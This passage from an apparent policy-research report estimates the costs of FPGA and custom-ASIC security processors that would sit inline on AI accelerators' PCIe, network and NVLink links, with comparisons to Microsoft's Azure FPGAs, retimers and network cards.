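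The ports are a tighter limit. Current 400 Gb/s links often use four lanes at 100 Gb/s each, about three times the speed of the KU15P's fastest lanes. The designer would have to add a converter chip, called a gearbox, on each side to spread the traffic over 16 slower lanes. Together, the two sides would use all 32 of the KU15P's fastest lanes. The device could still be built, but the gearboxes would add to its price and power use, and Cankaya's calculation does not include them.

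A PCIe 5 x16 host link also needs 32 lanes, each at 32 Gb/s. The KU15P's lanes can nominally run at that speed, but its built-in PCIe controllers can't. In x16 mode, they only support up to PCIe 3, which provides a quarter of the required bandwidth. The chip has enough logic for the hashing, since 1,024 Gb/s over both directions needs about 30 circuits, or 32% of the LUTs. A PCIe 5 device would need a newer chip, such as a version of the Agilex 7 with two x16 controllers, one for the CPU and one for the accelerator. The $4,000 estimate doesn't apply to such a chip.

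### Microsoft's million FPGAs

Microsoft's Catapult project, described in 2014, is the largest precedent for putting an FPGA in every server. It used FPGAs to rank Bing search results. The designers connected the FPGAs in each rack through their own network, separate from the main one, so that a faulty board couldn't disconnect a server. Microsoft allowed the boards to add up to 30% to a server's total cost of ownership and 10% to its power. These limits are far looser than the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable for flexHEG, but Catapult's boards nearly doubled the number of searches each server could rank.

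By 2016, Microsoft had described a second design, in which the FPGA was cabled between the server's network card and the switch at the top of the rack. Every packet between the server and the network passed through the FPGA, as it would through an interlock. Firestone and colleagues report that Microsoft put these boards in all new Azure servers from late 2015 and had them in more than a million servers by 2018.

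In Azure, the FPGA applied each customer's network rules, such as access restrictions and address translation. When a new connection began, the FPGA passed its first packet to software on the host, which worked out what the rules required and stored the result in a table. The FPGA then handled the remaining packets. It kept the entries for 2,048 connections on the chip and about a million more in attached memory. This used a third of the logic in an Intel Stratix V D5, and the board added less than a microsecond of delay. A second version, for 50 Gb/s networks, used a newer Arria 10 FPGA and put the network card's chip on the same board, which eliminated a separate board and a cable.

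Microsoft chose FPGAs over ASICs mainly because its requirements kept changing. A new ASIC arrived one to two years after the team specified it and then had to last the five-year life of a server, so the designers would have had to predict requirements up to seven years ahead. Microsoft also considered network cards with many small processor cores, but these often delayed packets by 10 microseconds or more and scaled poorly above 40 Gb/s.

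The remaining option was to do the work on the server's own CPU. Without the FPGA, moving data at full speed occupied several cores, each of which Azure could have rented out for 10–11 cents an hour, or at most about $4,500 over the life of a server. Some cores stay unsold and many customers get discounts, but a board costing thousands of dollars can still pay for itself by freeing several cores. Microsoft probably paid much less than Cankaya's price per chip, because a million chips at $4,000 each would have cost $4 billion.

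A security processor brings in no comparable income to offset its price. It might free some CPU time if it also did the network card's work, but a device that only inspects or encrypts traffic just adds cost. Microsoft's decision is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would willingly pay for FPGA boards, though it is good evidence that a company can build, power and maintain them in huge numbers.

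Firestone and colleagues found that failure rates stayed low, and that memory failed more often than the FPGA or any other part. When Microsoft updated a board, it switched off the acceleration and let host software apply the rules for a while, which customers noticed only as slower networking. But a security processor can't hand its work to software that the operator controls. Unless a second trusted device takes over during an update, traffic has to stop or go unchecked.

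Frequent updates were also the reason Microsoft bought FPGAs. It could test a new configuration on live traffic and fix it later because it owned both the boards and the servers. Under a treaty, several parties that don't trust each other would have to audit and approve each configuration. They could still repair a flaw without replacing the chip, but they couldn't make changes as often as Microsoft did.

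Microsoft has since turned to custom silicon for some of this work. In November 2024 it announced its first in-house DPU, the Azure Boost DPU, which combines networking, storage and security functions. Azure's million FPGA boards are therefore best treated as evidence of what was practical at 40 and 50 Gb/s. A 400 Gb/s link is eight to ten times as fast, and an 800 Gb/s link is 16 to 20 times as fast.

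FPGAs have also handled faster links, in smaller numbers. Cankaya lists several commercial products, including Napatech cards that capture two 200 Gb/s streams without losing packets, and devices that the German stock exchange uses to record and timestamp trading traffic. Infodas SDoT, a German-made card, is approved for classified networks up to the SECRET level. Its makers load the FPGA's configuration in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory, so someone who tampers with the chip during manufacturing can't know exactly which circuit it will contain. These products support the claim that FPGAs can inspect traffic at 400 Gb/s, but most only record it without encrypting it.

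### Why one FPGA can't guard NVLink

An inline device on a Hopper GPU's NVLink needs 72 lanes at 100 Gb/s. The VP1802, one of the largest FPGAs, has 70 lanes that can run at that speed, two too few. Blackwell also needs 72 lanes, but at 200 Gb/s, nearly twice the speed the VP1802's lanes can reach. With gearboxes to split each Blackwell lane into two, the device would need 144 lanes at 100 Gb/s, slightly more than two VP1802s provide. Rubin would need 288, slightly more than four provide.

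Designers could divide Blackwell's 18 NVLink links among several FPGAs, but the encryption engines would then be a bottleneck. The VP1802's engines handle 1,600 Gb/s, less than a quarter of what Blackwell's NVLink carries in one direction, and making up the difference with programmable logic would be expensive.

Handling the signals is harder still. NVLink runs over copper inside a rack, and Cankaya notes that a passive device can't split a copper signal as it can split light in a fibre. At these speeds, the receiver may have to reconstruct a signal that has lost up to 45 decibels, or all but about 1/30,000 of its power. The device would then have to understand NVLink's proprietary protocol well enough to forward traffic without breaking the connection. More FPGAs wouldn't help with that, and only Nvidia can supply the missing specifications.

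Delay is another obstacle. Cankaya considers a current retimer's 60-nanosecond delay significant on these links. Azure's FPGA added up to a microsecond, about 16 times as much. That delay is tolerable between servers, but accelerators exchange partial results over NVLink many times during a calculation, so they would spend more of their time waiting.

### Three FPGAs and a vote

Three redundant FPGAs with voting would combine two of the safeguards against hidden backdoors that Petrie and Aarne suggest, but would triple the cost of the chips.

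The table applies Cankaya's $4,000 figure to the scale-out links of recent accelerators, assuming one KU15P per 400 Gb/s of link speed. It excludes gearboxes, boards and the voting circuit. A single larger FPGA might replace several KU15Ps on the faster links, at a different price.

| Scale-out link per accelerator | KU15Ps per copy | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 1 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
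| 800 Gb/s | 2 | $8,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| 1,600 Gb/s | 4 | $16,000 | $32,000 | $48,000 |

At Cankaya's more cautious price of $5,000, every figure is 25% higher, so three copies on a 1,600 Gb/s link would cost $60,000 per accelerator.

Voting also needs its own hardware. If all three FPGAs process the full traffic, a voting chip has to send each of them a copy, compare their outputs and forward the version that at least two agree on. For a 400 Gb/s link with four lanes on each side, this chip needs eight lanes for the link and eight for each FPGA, or 32 in all, four times as many as a single interlock needs. Everyone also has to trust the voting chip, which brings back the problem that voting was meant to solve, though the chip can be much simpler than the FPGAs and so easier to inspect.

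The three FPGAs must also produce identical outputs. AES-GCM always gives the same result for the same key, counter and data, so encrypted traffic is easy to compare. But each security processor is supposed to generate its own random session keys, and if the three FPGAs did so independently, their outputs would not match. They would need a way to agree on random numbers that none of them controls.

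It would be much cheaper to vote only on decisions, such as which accelerators may exchange data or whether to accept an update. Petrie and Aarne describe the vote as a way to choose "which action to take", which fits this design. One fast FPGA would handle the traffic, and three small processors would control it. This would avoid tripling the cost of the fast chip, but a backdoor in that chip could still leak data or let forbidden traffic through without a vote.

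With two copies, the device could detect a disagreement but not determine which output is correct, so it could block traffic whenever the outputs differ. An inspector may accept this, since a compromised chip would cause a visible stoppage rather than a secret violation. The operator would like it less, because a fault or backdoor in either chip could halt the accelerator.

Cankaya and colleagues have another way to avoid needing a jointly trusted processor. In their design for the links at a data centre's edge, the inspector's processor hashes the traffic, and a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends to the inspector. The operator, who already has the original data, recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. For random numbers, the two sides use a coin-flip protocol that neither can control. Splitters are much cheaper than two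 more FPGAs, so this is probably the better option for hashing traffic on optical fibres, but it can't replace voting on copper links.

It may also be hard to find a different manufacturer for each of the three chips. Firestone and colleagues counted only two strong FPGA vendors in 2018, now AMD and Altera, so the third chip would have to come from a smaller company such as Achronix. Moving a design between vendors is feasible, as Microsoft did with Catapult before the first pilot, but the slowest of the three chips would limit the speed of the whole group.

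Supply could be a bigger constraint than price. Cankaya roughly estimates from manufacturers' revenue that annual production of mid-range and high-end FPGAs is in the low millions, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI accelerators are equivalent to about 15 million H100s. If manufacturers made three million suitable FPGAs a year and each of 15 million accelerators needed one, equipping them all would take five years of total production. With three per accelerator, it would take 15 years. The actual number of accelerators is smaller, because a newer chip counts as several H100s, but newer chips also have faster links and would need more or larger FPGAs.

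Cankaya's own plan for taps needs far fewer, about four to seven FPGAs for every 256 accelerators. The published total is roughly 1.6–2.7 million FPGAs worldwide, but that matches a stock of 100 million H100 equivalents, Cankaya's figure for 2027, not the 15 million the calculation is supposed to use. For 15 million, the same ratios give about 230,000–410,000 FPGAs, which the industry could plausibly supply within a year.

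## The custom ASIC route: design cost, unit cost and break-even volume

A custom chip for a PCIe 5 host link would probably sell for less than $100, compared with the roughly $4,000 that Cankaya gives for a mid-range FPGA. But the buyer would first have to spend about $10–25 million on masks, licences and layout. A chip fast enough for Blackwell's NVLink would sell for about $500, after an upfront cost of $43–103 million. Both estimates exclude the labour for logic, firmware and certification, much of which an FPGA design also needs.

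### Masks, licences and layout

A photomask is the stencil for one layer of a chip, and every design needs its own set. The price depends on the node, the generation of manufacturing process, which the industry labels in nanometres. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a cost model for data-centre ASICs, puts a mask set at $2.25 million for 28 nm and $5.7 million for 16 nm. Prices fall as a process ages, and according to Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs*, a 28 nm set cost about $1.5 million in 2018, half its launch price. For newer nodes, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) puts a set at over $10 million for 7 nm and close to $40 million for 3 nm. A 5 nm set should cost between those two amounts, at a guess $15–25 million.

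Designers usually license difficult circuits such as SerDes lanes instead of designing their own. *Moonwalk* lists late-2016 prices for a 16 nm design of $775,000 for the circuits that drive a PCIe link, $125,000 for the controller, $50,000 for a clock generator and $100,000 for standard cells and memory. The total is $1.05 million, but for a much slower version of PCIe. We assume that current blocks cost $2–5 million for PCIe 5 plus an encryption engine, and $10–25 million for 200 Gb/s lanes plus encryption.

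Physical design turns the finished logic into a layout that a factory can make. Khazraee and colleagues price this labour at 13 cents per gate for 28 nm and 26 cents for 16 nm, counting repeated blocks only once. The engineers' software adds about $1.50 for each dollar of labour. Five million gates should be enough for three of CAST's AES-GCM engines, packet filters and a small control processor. At 16 nm, laying them out would cost $1.3 million in labour and $2 million in software. For 5 nm, the table assumes roughly four times as much. *ChipletPart* (2025) uses a similar increase, 4.6 times, for the step from 45 nm to 10 nm.

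The first batch of 25 wafers, used for testing, costs about $280,000 at the 2016 price for 16 nm, and designing the package costs another $105,000. The table also includes the cost of one corrected version of the chip, which could need from a third of the masks to a complete new set. The cost of the test set-up, which consists of the fixtures and programs a factory uses to check each chip, is another assumption.

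| One-time silicon cost | PCIe 5 device, 16 nm | Blackwell NVLink device, 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| First mask set | $3–6 million | $15–25 million |
| Licensed blocks | $2–5 million | $10–25 million |
| Physical design, with software | $3–5 million | $10–20 million |
| Prototype wafers and package design | $0.5–1 million | $1–3 million |
| Masks for one corrected version | $1–6 million | $5–25 million |
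| Test set-up | $0.5–2 million | $2–5 million |
| Total | $10–25 million | $43–103 million |

Using 28 nm instead of 16 nm would cut the cost of masks, licences, physical design and package design from $10.2 million to $4.8 million at *Moonwalk* prices. But the lanes might be too slow. AMD's 16 nm KU15P has 32 Gb/s lanes, a speed close to the limit at 28 nm.

### Why the best-known estimates are so much higher

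The usually quoted estimates of chip design cost come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* reports them as about $40 million at 28 nm, $217 million at 7 nm, $416 million at 5 nm and $590 million at 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports the estimate for 2 nm as $725 million.

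*Moonwalk* gives totals at the low extreme for four kinds of accelerator, from Bitcoin mining to video transcoding: $2.8–5.0 million at 28 nm and $6.4–10.1 million at 16 nm. IBS's 28 nm figure is 8 to 14 times as high.

Much of this gap comes from differences in what the estimates describe. ETNews notes that IBS's survey gives the maximum cost, and that the 2 nm figure is for a fairly large chip. Software ($314 million) and verification ($154 million) make up nearly two-thirds of the 2 nm figure. A flagship processor needs drivers, compilers and libraries for thousands of customers, and its designers have to check how dozens of different units behave together. A security processor runs only its own firmware. Most of its fast logic consists of identical encryption engines, and it uses licensed lanes that the supplier has already tested in silicon.

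*Moonwalk* is too optimistic for a security chip, though. It budgets at most 30 person-months, at 2016 salaries, for designing and testing the logic, and includes only one mask set. A security chip needs much more verification than a Bitcoin miner, because a flaw that causes occasional wrong answers is a nuisance in a miner but may make a security chip worthless.

Actual spending by small companies is the most useful check on these estimates. SemiAnalysis rejects the high industry totals and says that several start-ups it worked with built leading-edge 7 nm chips for $50–75 million, including all software, design and manufacturing preparation. That is about a quarter to a third of IBS's 7 nm figure. This spending also suggests that $43–103 million is about right for the silicon costs of an NVLink-scale chip, since 5 nm masks and 200 Gb/s lanes cost more than those used at 7 nm.

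### What each chip costs to make

A factory makes many copies of a chip on one silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies. The cost of a working die is the price of the wafer divided by the number of dies that work. For most chips, the amount of logic determines the die area. An inline device has little logic but many SerDes lanes, which have to sit along the edge of the die, so its size may instead depend on how much edge the lanes need.

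*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) cites a density of roughly 1 Tb/s per millimetre of edge for lanes of the 200 Gb/s class. A Blackwell NVLink device has 72 such lanes, or 14.4 Tb/s, and would need about 14.4 mm of edge at that density. But the figure is for an optical part, and lanes that drive lossy copper are probably larger. At half the density, the device would need 28.8 mm of edge, split equally between the side facing the GPU and the side facing the switch. A square die with 14.4 mm sides would have an area of about 200 mm². Encryption would fill only a few square millimetres, so a designer could make the die narrower and cheaper.

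If each 32 Gb/s lane on the PCIe device takes 0.3 mm of edge, 16 lanes take 4.8 mm, and a square die with 16 lanes on each of two sides has an area of 23 mm². Roughly doubling this to 50 mm² leaves plenty of room for encryption, buffers and a control processor.

Some dies fail because of defects, and larger dies fail more often. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that 40–70% of Blackwell's roughly 800 mm² dies work. If defects fall at random, even the 40% figure implies only 0.115 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 94% of the 50 mm² dies and 80% of the 200 mm² dies would work.

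Wafer prices are trade secrets, so outsiders must estimate them. *Moonwalk* gives $11,100 for 16 nm. For 5 nm, a 2020 model by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives $16,988, and Epoch AI uses $17,000 for Blackwell's process, a relative of 5 nm. SemiWiki disputes the CSET model because its capital costs diverge from SemiWiki's own estimates as nodes get smaller. The manufacturer, TSMC, also raised its prices for advanced nodes by around 5–10% in 2026, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. The table therefore uses $20,000, which equals the lower estimates TrendForce reports for a 3 nm wafer.

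| Step | PCIe 5 device, 16 nm | Blackwell NVLink device, 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 50 mm² | 200 mm² |
| Dies per 300 mm wafer | 1,319 | 306 |
| Share that work | 94% | 80% |
| Working dies per wafer | 1,240 | 245 |
| Wafer price | $11,100 | $20,000 |
| Cost per working die | $9 | $82 |
| Package (assumed) | $15 | $100 |
| Test (assumed) | $10 | $50 |
| Cost per good chip, if 5% fail after packaging | $36 | $244 |
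| Price if the supplier doubles its cost | $72 | $488 |

The number of dies per wafer is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus an allowance for incomplete dies around the rim (π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area)).

A published calculation for another chip suggests that these costs are realistic. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) prices a 520 mm² die at 28 nm, ten times the area of the PCIe device, at $52–65. A simple package adds $8 and testing adds $4. That chip has no fast network lanes, so its package price is a poor guide for chips that have them, and the table allows more. The package and test figures are the least reliable in the table, but the PCIe chip would still sell for only about $177 if both were three times as high.

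The volumes are also tiny for a chip factory. A single batch of 25 wafers would yield about 31,000 PCIe devices. A buyer that small can't expect good terms from TSMC, which is one reason to assume that it buys through a supplier that takes a large margin.

### How much an FPGA gives up

Kuon and Rose's *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007) is the classic comparison, using a 90 nm process for both. Circuits that used only an FPGA's programmable logic took on average 35 times the area of their ASIC versions, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times the power. Using the FPGA's built-in memories and multipliers reduced the average area gap to as little as 18 times, and Kuon and Rose thought that heavy use of them could bring it below five.

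Most of an FPGA's speed disadvantage against an ASIC comes from its wiring. An ASIC designer can run a wire directly between two points and choose its width and layer, while a signal in an FPGA has to pass through a series of switches. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) reports that in realistic FPGA designs, signals often spend two to five times as long in the wiring as in the logic.

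A newer comparison, *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026), found a smaller speed gap. A small circuit used in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast in a simulated 7 nm ASIC as in several FPGAs. The FPGAs were made on much older processes, which should have widened the gap, but the circuit fills only about 280 lookup tables and so avoids the long wires that slow down larger designs. The paper doesn't establish which type of chip uses less power, because its two estimates for the same ASIC circuit are 11 and 101 milliwatts, compared with 50 for the FPGA.

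For a security processor, the gap in silicon area between an FPGA and an ASIC should be well below Kuon and Rose's average, because an FPGA also does much of the work in fixed circuits. Microsoft's engineers estimated the gap at only two to three times for their network card.

Yet $4,000 is more than 50 times the estimated price of the PCIe chip, a difference too large for area alone to explain. The FPGA buyer also pays for thousands of lookup tables that the design doesn't use, and for the FPGA maker's engineering, software and profit. Those parts of the price are negotiable, which matters a good deal for the next calculation.

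### The crossover volume

Leaving power aside, each route costs its one-time engineering plus a fixed amount for each of V units, the same split that *Mozart* (2025), a framework for designing custom chips from smaller parts, uses:

ASIC total = ASIC one-time cost + V × ASIC unit cost

FPGA total = FPGA one-time cost + V × FPGA unit cost

The totals are equal at the crossover volume:

V = extra one-time cost of the ASIC ÷ (FPGA unit cost − ASIC unit cost)

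Only the ASIC's extra one-time cost counts toward the break-even volume, because both routes share the rest. For example, if an ASIC adds $50 million in one-time costs and each unit costs $300, compared with $4,000 for an FPGA, the break-even volume is $50 million ÷ $3,700, or about 13,500 units. The table repeats this calculation with the estimates above. It includes only silicon costs in the extra cost, although an ASIC also needs more verification than an FPGA.

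| Case | Extra one-time cost | FPGA price | ASIC price | Crossover volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | $50 million | $4,000 | $300 | 13,500 |
| PCIe 5 device, low estimate | $10 million | $4,000 | $72 | 2,500 |
| PCIe 5 device, high estimate | $25 million | $4,000 | $72 | 6,400 |
| High estimate, discounted FPGA | $25 million | $1,000 | $72 | 27,000 |
| IBS's maximum for a 7 nm chip | $217 million | $4,000 | $300 | 59,000 |

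The $4,000 FPGA has no controller for PCIe 5 x16, and one that does would probably cost more, so the break-even volume against a suitable FPGA could be lower than the table indicates. A large discount on the FPGA would raise it. The fourth row shows that the FPGA's price matters at least as much as the exact cost of the masks.

Voting among three processors doesn't change the break-even volume much. Three independent ASICs from three factories would triple the one-time cost, but they would also triple the saving per accelerator, because each accelerator would otherwise need three FPGAs. If several accelerators share one device, the programme has to cover proportionally more accelerators to reach the same number of units.

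These break-even volumes are all small compared with the market for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Its figures for individual models add up to at least 7.8 million in 2024, or 21,000 a day, including some less powerful chips that a treaty might not cover. The high estimate for the PCIe device equals about seven hours of those shipments. Combining IBS's $217 million estimate with a $1,000 FPGA gives a break-even volume of 310,000 units, or about two weeks of shipments.

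Shipments have grown since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion here.

A programme covering most new accelerators would therefore pass the break-even volume almost at once, but a pilot might never reach it. Guarding a single cluster of 2,000 accelerators with FPGAs would cost $8 million, less than the lowest estimate for preparing an ASIC. The number of designs also matters, because each has its own break-even volume. A PCIe device could work with many makes of accelerator, while an NVLink device would work only with Nvidia's, and perhaps with only one generation of them.

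For NVLink, there is no break-even volume between an FPGA and an ASIC, because no single FPGA has enough fast lanes. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, the ASIC's one-time cost of $43–103 million comes to $430–1,030 each. Spread over the 4.5–5.0 million Blackwell units in Epoch AI's cost model, it would be $9–23 each, but only if Nvidia supplied the specifications.

### Delays, flaws and ciphers

An FPGA is available now, while Microsoft's engineers expected an ASIC to take one to two years from specification to delivery. It can take longer if the chip needs several revisions. Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions, according to SemiAnalysis. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had been through 12 versions by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready to ship in volume. Each revision takes a few months because the factory has to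 make new masks and run new wafers. These chips are far more complicated than a security processor, but Intel also has far more experience than a new programme would.

Accelerators sold before the ASIC was ready would still matter once it arrived. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that older accelerators stay useful for frontier development for 2.7–3.9 years after a new generation appears. A programme that needed security processors sooner could install FPGAs first and switch to ASICs later, but this would be expensive. Ten thousand FPGAs would cost $40 million, more than the whole silicon budget for the PCIe ASIC.

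A realistic budget includes at least one corrected version of the chip. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on ASIC projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' Harry Foster put the historical rate at around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Part of this decline may be due to the survey itself. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that recruitment methods changed in 2024, and that people working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators are especially well represented among the 320 ASIC participants. A small chip made mostly of licensed blocks should do better than 5%. But respondents listed security problems among the causes of failure, and those matter more for a security processor than for most chips.

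FPGA designs also have flaws, and the same study found that more of these flaws now reach production, but an FPGA's owner can load a corrected configuration. If a flaw in an ASIC's fixed logic is found after installation and firmware can't work around it, someone has to replace the chip.

A million PCIe ASICs would cost $72 million, plus up to $25 million in one-time costs. If a flaw meant redesigning and replacing every chip, that would cost about $97 million again, still far less than the $4 billion for a million FPGAs at Cankaya's price. The chip price excludes the larger costs of replacement. Technicians would have to open a million tamper-protected enclosures while inspectors watched, and each accelerator would have to stop or run unguarded in the meantime. If an attacker discovered the flaw first, the security guarantees could also be worthless for as long as the redesign takes.

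The cipher in a fixed chip also can't be replaced, which would matter if cryptographers found a weakness in AES-GCM or a country joining a treaty insisted on its own cipher. This risk is limited because only bulk encryption needs fixed circuits for speed, and AES with 256-bit keys is among the most thoroughly studied ciphers in use. The public-key methods that exchange keys and check signatures are more likely to change, because quantum computers threaten the older ones. These methods run only occasionally, so the control processor can handle them in firmware, which the parties can update.

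Adding a second cipher from the start would be a cheap precaution. At $9 for 50 mm², silicon at 16 nm costs about 18 cents per square millimetre, so 3 mm² of spare encryption engines would add only about 50 cents to the cost of the die. In a small programme, the licence and extra verification would cost more than that per chip. The spare also helps only if the designers correctly guess which cipher they will need.

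### Between an FPGA and a separate ASIC

One compromise is an ASIC with a small region of FPGA logic, which the owner could reconfigure to change packet rules or add a hash function. By Kuon and Rose's average, a function that takes 1 mm² of fixed logic would take 35 mm² in this region and add about $6 of silicon at 16 nm. That is about a sixth of the cost of a $36 chip, though the chip would still be far cheaper than a $4,000 FPGA. The region would run several times slower than the fixed logic, so it couldn't easily take over line-rate encryption if the main cipher failed. It would also add a licence fee, and auditors would have to check each new configuration.

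Designers can also split a chip into chiplets, small dies that share one package. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so four 50 mm² dies would cost about $65 at the 5 nm wafer price, compared with $82 for the single 200 mm² die. But the base layer that connects them could easily cost more than the $17 saved. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* allows $35 for one in an eight-chiplet package, plus $12 for assembly. Chiplets are more attractive if the buyer can get the SerDes part ready-made and design only the security logic, in an older and cheaper process. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, finds that one-time costs make small chiplets less economical at low volumes because each needs its own masks, unless several products can use the same ones.

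Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting the security processor in the accelerator's own package, as a chiplet beside the main die. The very short connections would avoid most of the long-distance SerDes lanes. But when a package fails its final test, the manufacturer loses everything in it. On Epoch AI's central figures, a B200's memory costs about $2,880, and its two large dies cost about $870 by the die-cost method used above. If 85% of packages pass and the extra chiplet lowers that to 84%, the loss adds about $50 to the cost of each accelerator, more than the $36 it would cost to make a separate PCIe device. This design also depends entirely on the accelerator maker, and it can't protect accelerators already in use.

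Licensing the security logic as a block inside another company's network chip would probably have the lowest silicon cost, because it adds only its own area. At the 5 nm prices above, 5 mm² would cost about $2. Petrie and Aarne recommend making such a block open source, so that several manufacturers could build it into their chips and outsiders could compare random samples with the published design. The rest of the network chip would remain proprietary, though. Auditors would have to verify that traffic can't bypass the block and that nothing else on the chip can read its keys, which is much harder than inspecting a small, single-purpose chip. The security processor also couldn't ship until the manufacturer released its next network chip.

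## What retimers, network cards and DPUs already cost

A chip that repeats the signals on a PCIe 5 x16 link sells for about $70, and a complete network card that can encrypt 800 Gb/s sells for $2,000–2,500. Compared with these prices, the estimated $72 for a custom PCIe security chip seems close to the minimum, and the estimated $4,000 for a security FPGA on a 400 Gb/s link seems a lot to pay.

### Retimers and PCIe switches

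High-speed signals fade and blur as they travel through copper. A PCIe 5 signal may lose up to 36 decibels between two chips, which leaves about 1/4,000 of its power. *Astera Labs IPO* (Patel and Ontiveros, 2024) explains that a retimer partway along the path recovers the data and the clock embedded in it, then sends out a fresh copy. A redriver, which is a simpler part, only amplifies the signal and its noise.

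A retimer follows enough of the PCIe protocol to set up the link and can report on signal quality. But it doesn't interpret packets, hold keys or apply rules, so it can't block one transfer and let the next one through. An inline security processor has to do everything a retimer does, with the same 16 lanes on each side, in addition to its security work.

Most PCIe 5 systems with a retimer use Astera Labs' Aries. In February 2026, Mouser's *PT5161LXS* listed the 16-lane version at $92.50 for one and $69.07 each for 120. In June, DigiKey's *PT5161LXS* listed it at $92.87 for one and $73.63 each for 25. The package measures 22.8 by 8.9 mm, about four times the area of the 50 mm² die assumed for the PCIe security chip.

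The retimer's price is very close to the $72 estimated for that chip, partly by luck, because the estimate just doubled a manufacturing cost of $36. Suppliers may charge more than double. Patel and Ontiveros put the gross margins of Broadcom and Marvell, which dominate data-centre switching and signal-processing chips, above 65%. At 65%, a chip that costs $36 to make would sell for $103. At the same margins, a $69 retimer costs at most $24 to make, so $36 is a plausible manufacturing cost for a chip that also encrypts and filters.

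Retimer buyers can also use competition between suppliers to negotiate better terms. According to ServeTheHome's *Astera Labs Fires Back at Broadcom with Aries 6 Retimer*, Broadcom left the PCIe retimer market and then announced its return shortly before Astera presented its next model. Marvell sells a competing 16-lane part, the *Alaska P Gen6 16L PCIe Retimer*. A security chip would probably have only one supplier at first, so its buyers would have less bargaining power.

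The cheap retimers are also a generation or two behind. Astera Labs (2024) doubled the speed of each lane with the Aries 6, whose 16-lane version draws 11 watts, according to Converge Digest's *Astera Labs intros low-power PCIe 6.x/CXL 3.x* (2024). The Aries 7 doubles the speed again, to 128 Gb/s per lane (*Aries 7 PCIe Smart Retimer*). A security processor for PCIe 5 could therefore be obsolete for new servers while the accelerators it protects are still in use.

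A PCIe switch connects several devices and reads the address in each packet to decide where to send it. Broadcom's *PEX89000 Series featuring PCIe Gen 5.0 ExpressFabric Technology* lists models with 32 to 144 lanes. Those with 48 or more have an on-chip dual-core Arm processor and a delay of 115 nanoseconds. The 48-lane model can sit inline on an x16 host link with 16 lanes left over, and it typically draws 23.7 watts. A switch can parse headers and run some software, but it is designed to deliver traffic, not to hash it or enforce an outsider's rules.

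Microchip's 100-lane PCIe 5 switch cost $974.84 for one, or $734 each for 100, in April 2026, according to Findchips' *PM50100K price and stock*. Guarding one x16 link takes 32 lanes, which is $235 of the $734 price. The 68-lane version costs slightly more per lane. DigiKey's *PM50068B1-FEI* lists it at £594.35, or about $11 per lane at $1.30 to the pound, compared with about $10 for the 100-lane switch bought singly.

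### Network cards and DPUs

A network card already sits where a security processor for the scale-out link would go. One such card, Nvidia's ConnectX-7, runs at 400 Gb/s. SHI's *NVIDIA ConnectX-7 MCX75310AAS-NEAT* priced it at $1,823 in July 2026, below a list price of $2,241. Supermicro charged $1,923.95 for a close variant before cutting the price.

The ConnectX-8 runs at 800 Gb/s and has programmable processing, which makes it a SmartNIC, though Nvidia calls it a "SuperNIC". Saitech's *NVIDIA 900-9X81E-00EX-ST0 ConnectX-8 C8180 HHHL SuperNIC 800Gbs Host Bus Adapter* listed it at $2,080 in June 2026, marked down from $2,768. Two months earlier, Central Computer's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 C8180 HHHL SuperNIC 800Gbs XDR IB* listed the same model at $2,519.99. Reseller prices for the same card can therefore differ by a fifth or more, even before any volume discount.

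The ConnectX-8 already has much of the hardware that a security processor needs. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA ConnectX-8 8180 800Gbs OSFP PCIe Gen6 x16 Adapter* lists traffic encryption under four standards, secure boot, protected firmware updates and attestation, in which the card proves cryptographically what firmware it runs. But the card is not independent of its maker and owner, because Nvidia controls the design and signs the firmware, and the operator normally decides which keys and rules the card uses.

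Nvidia gives the ConnectX-8's full power specifications only to customers who log in or contact a representative, but the card's components suggest a rough minimum. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that the card includes a 48-lane PCIe 6 switch. Broadcom's 48-lane PCIe 5 switch, whose lanes are half as fast, draws nearly 24 watts, so the ConnectX-8 probably draws at least that much when busy. An optical module in its port can add up to 17 watts.

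The ConnectX-8's successor, the ConnectX-9, runs at the same total speed. Chu and colleagues describe it as a largely iterative update whose main addition is support for 800 Gb/s Ethernet, so the ConnectX-8's price is a reasonable estimate of the ConnectX-9's.

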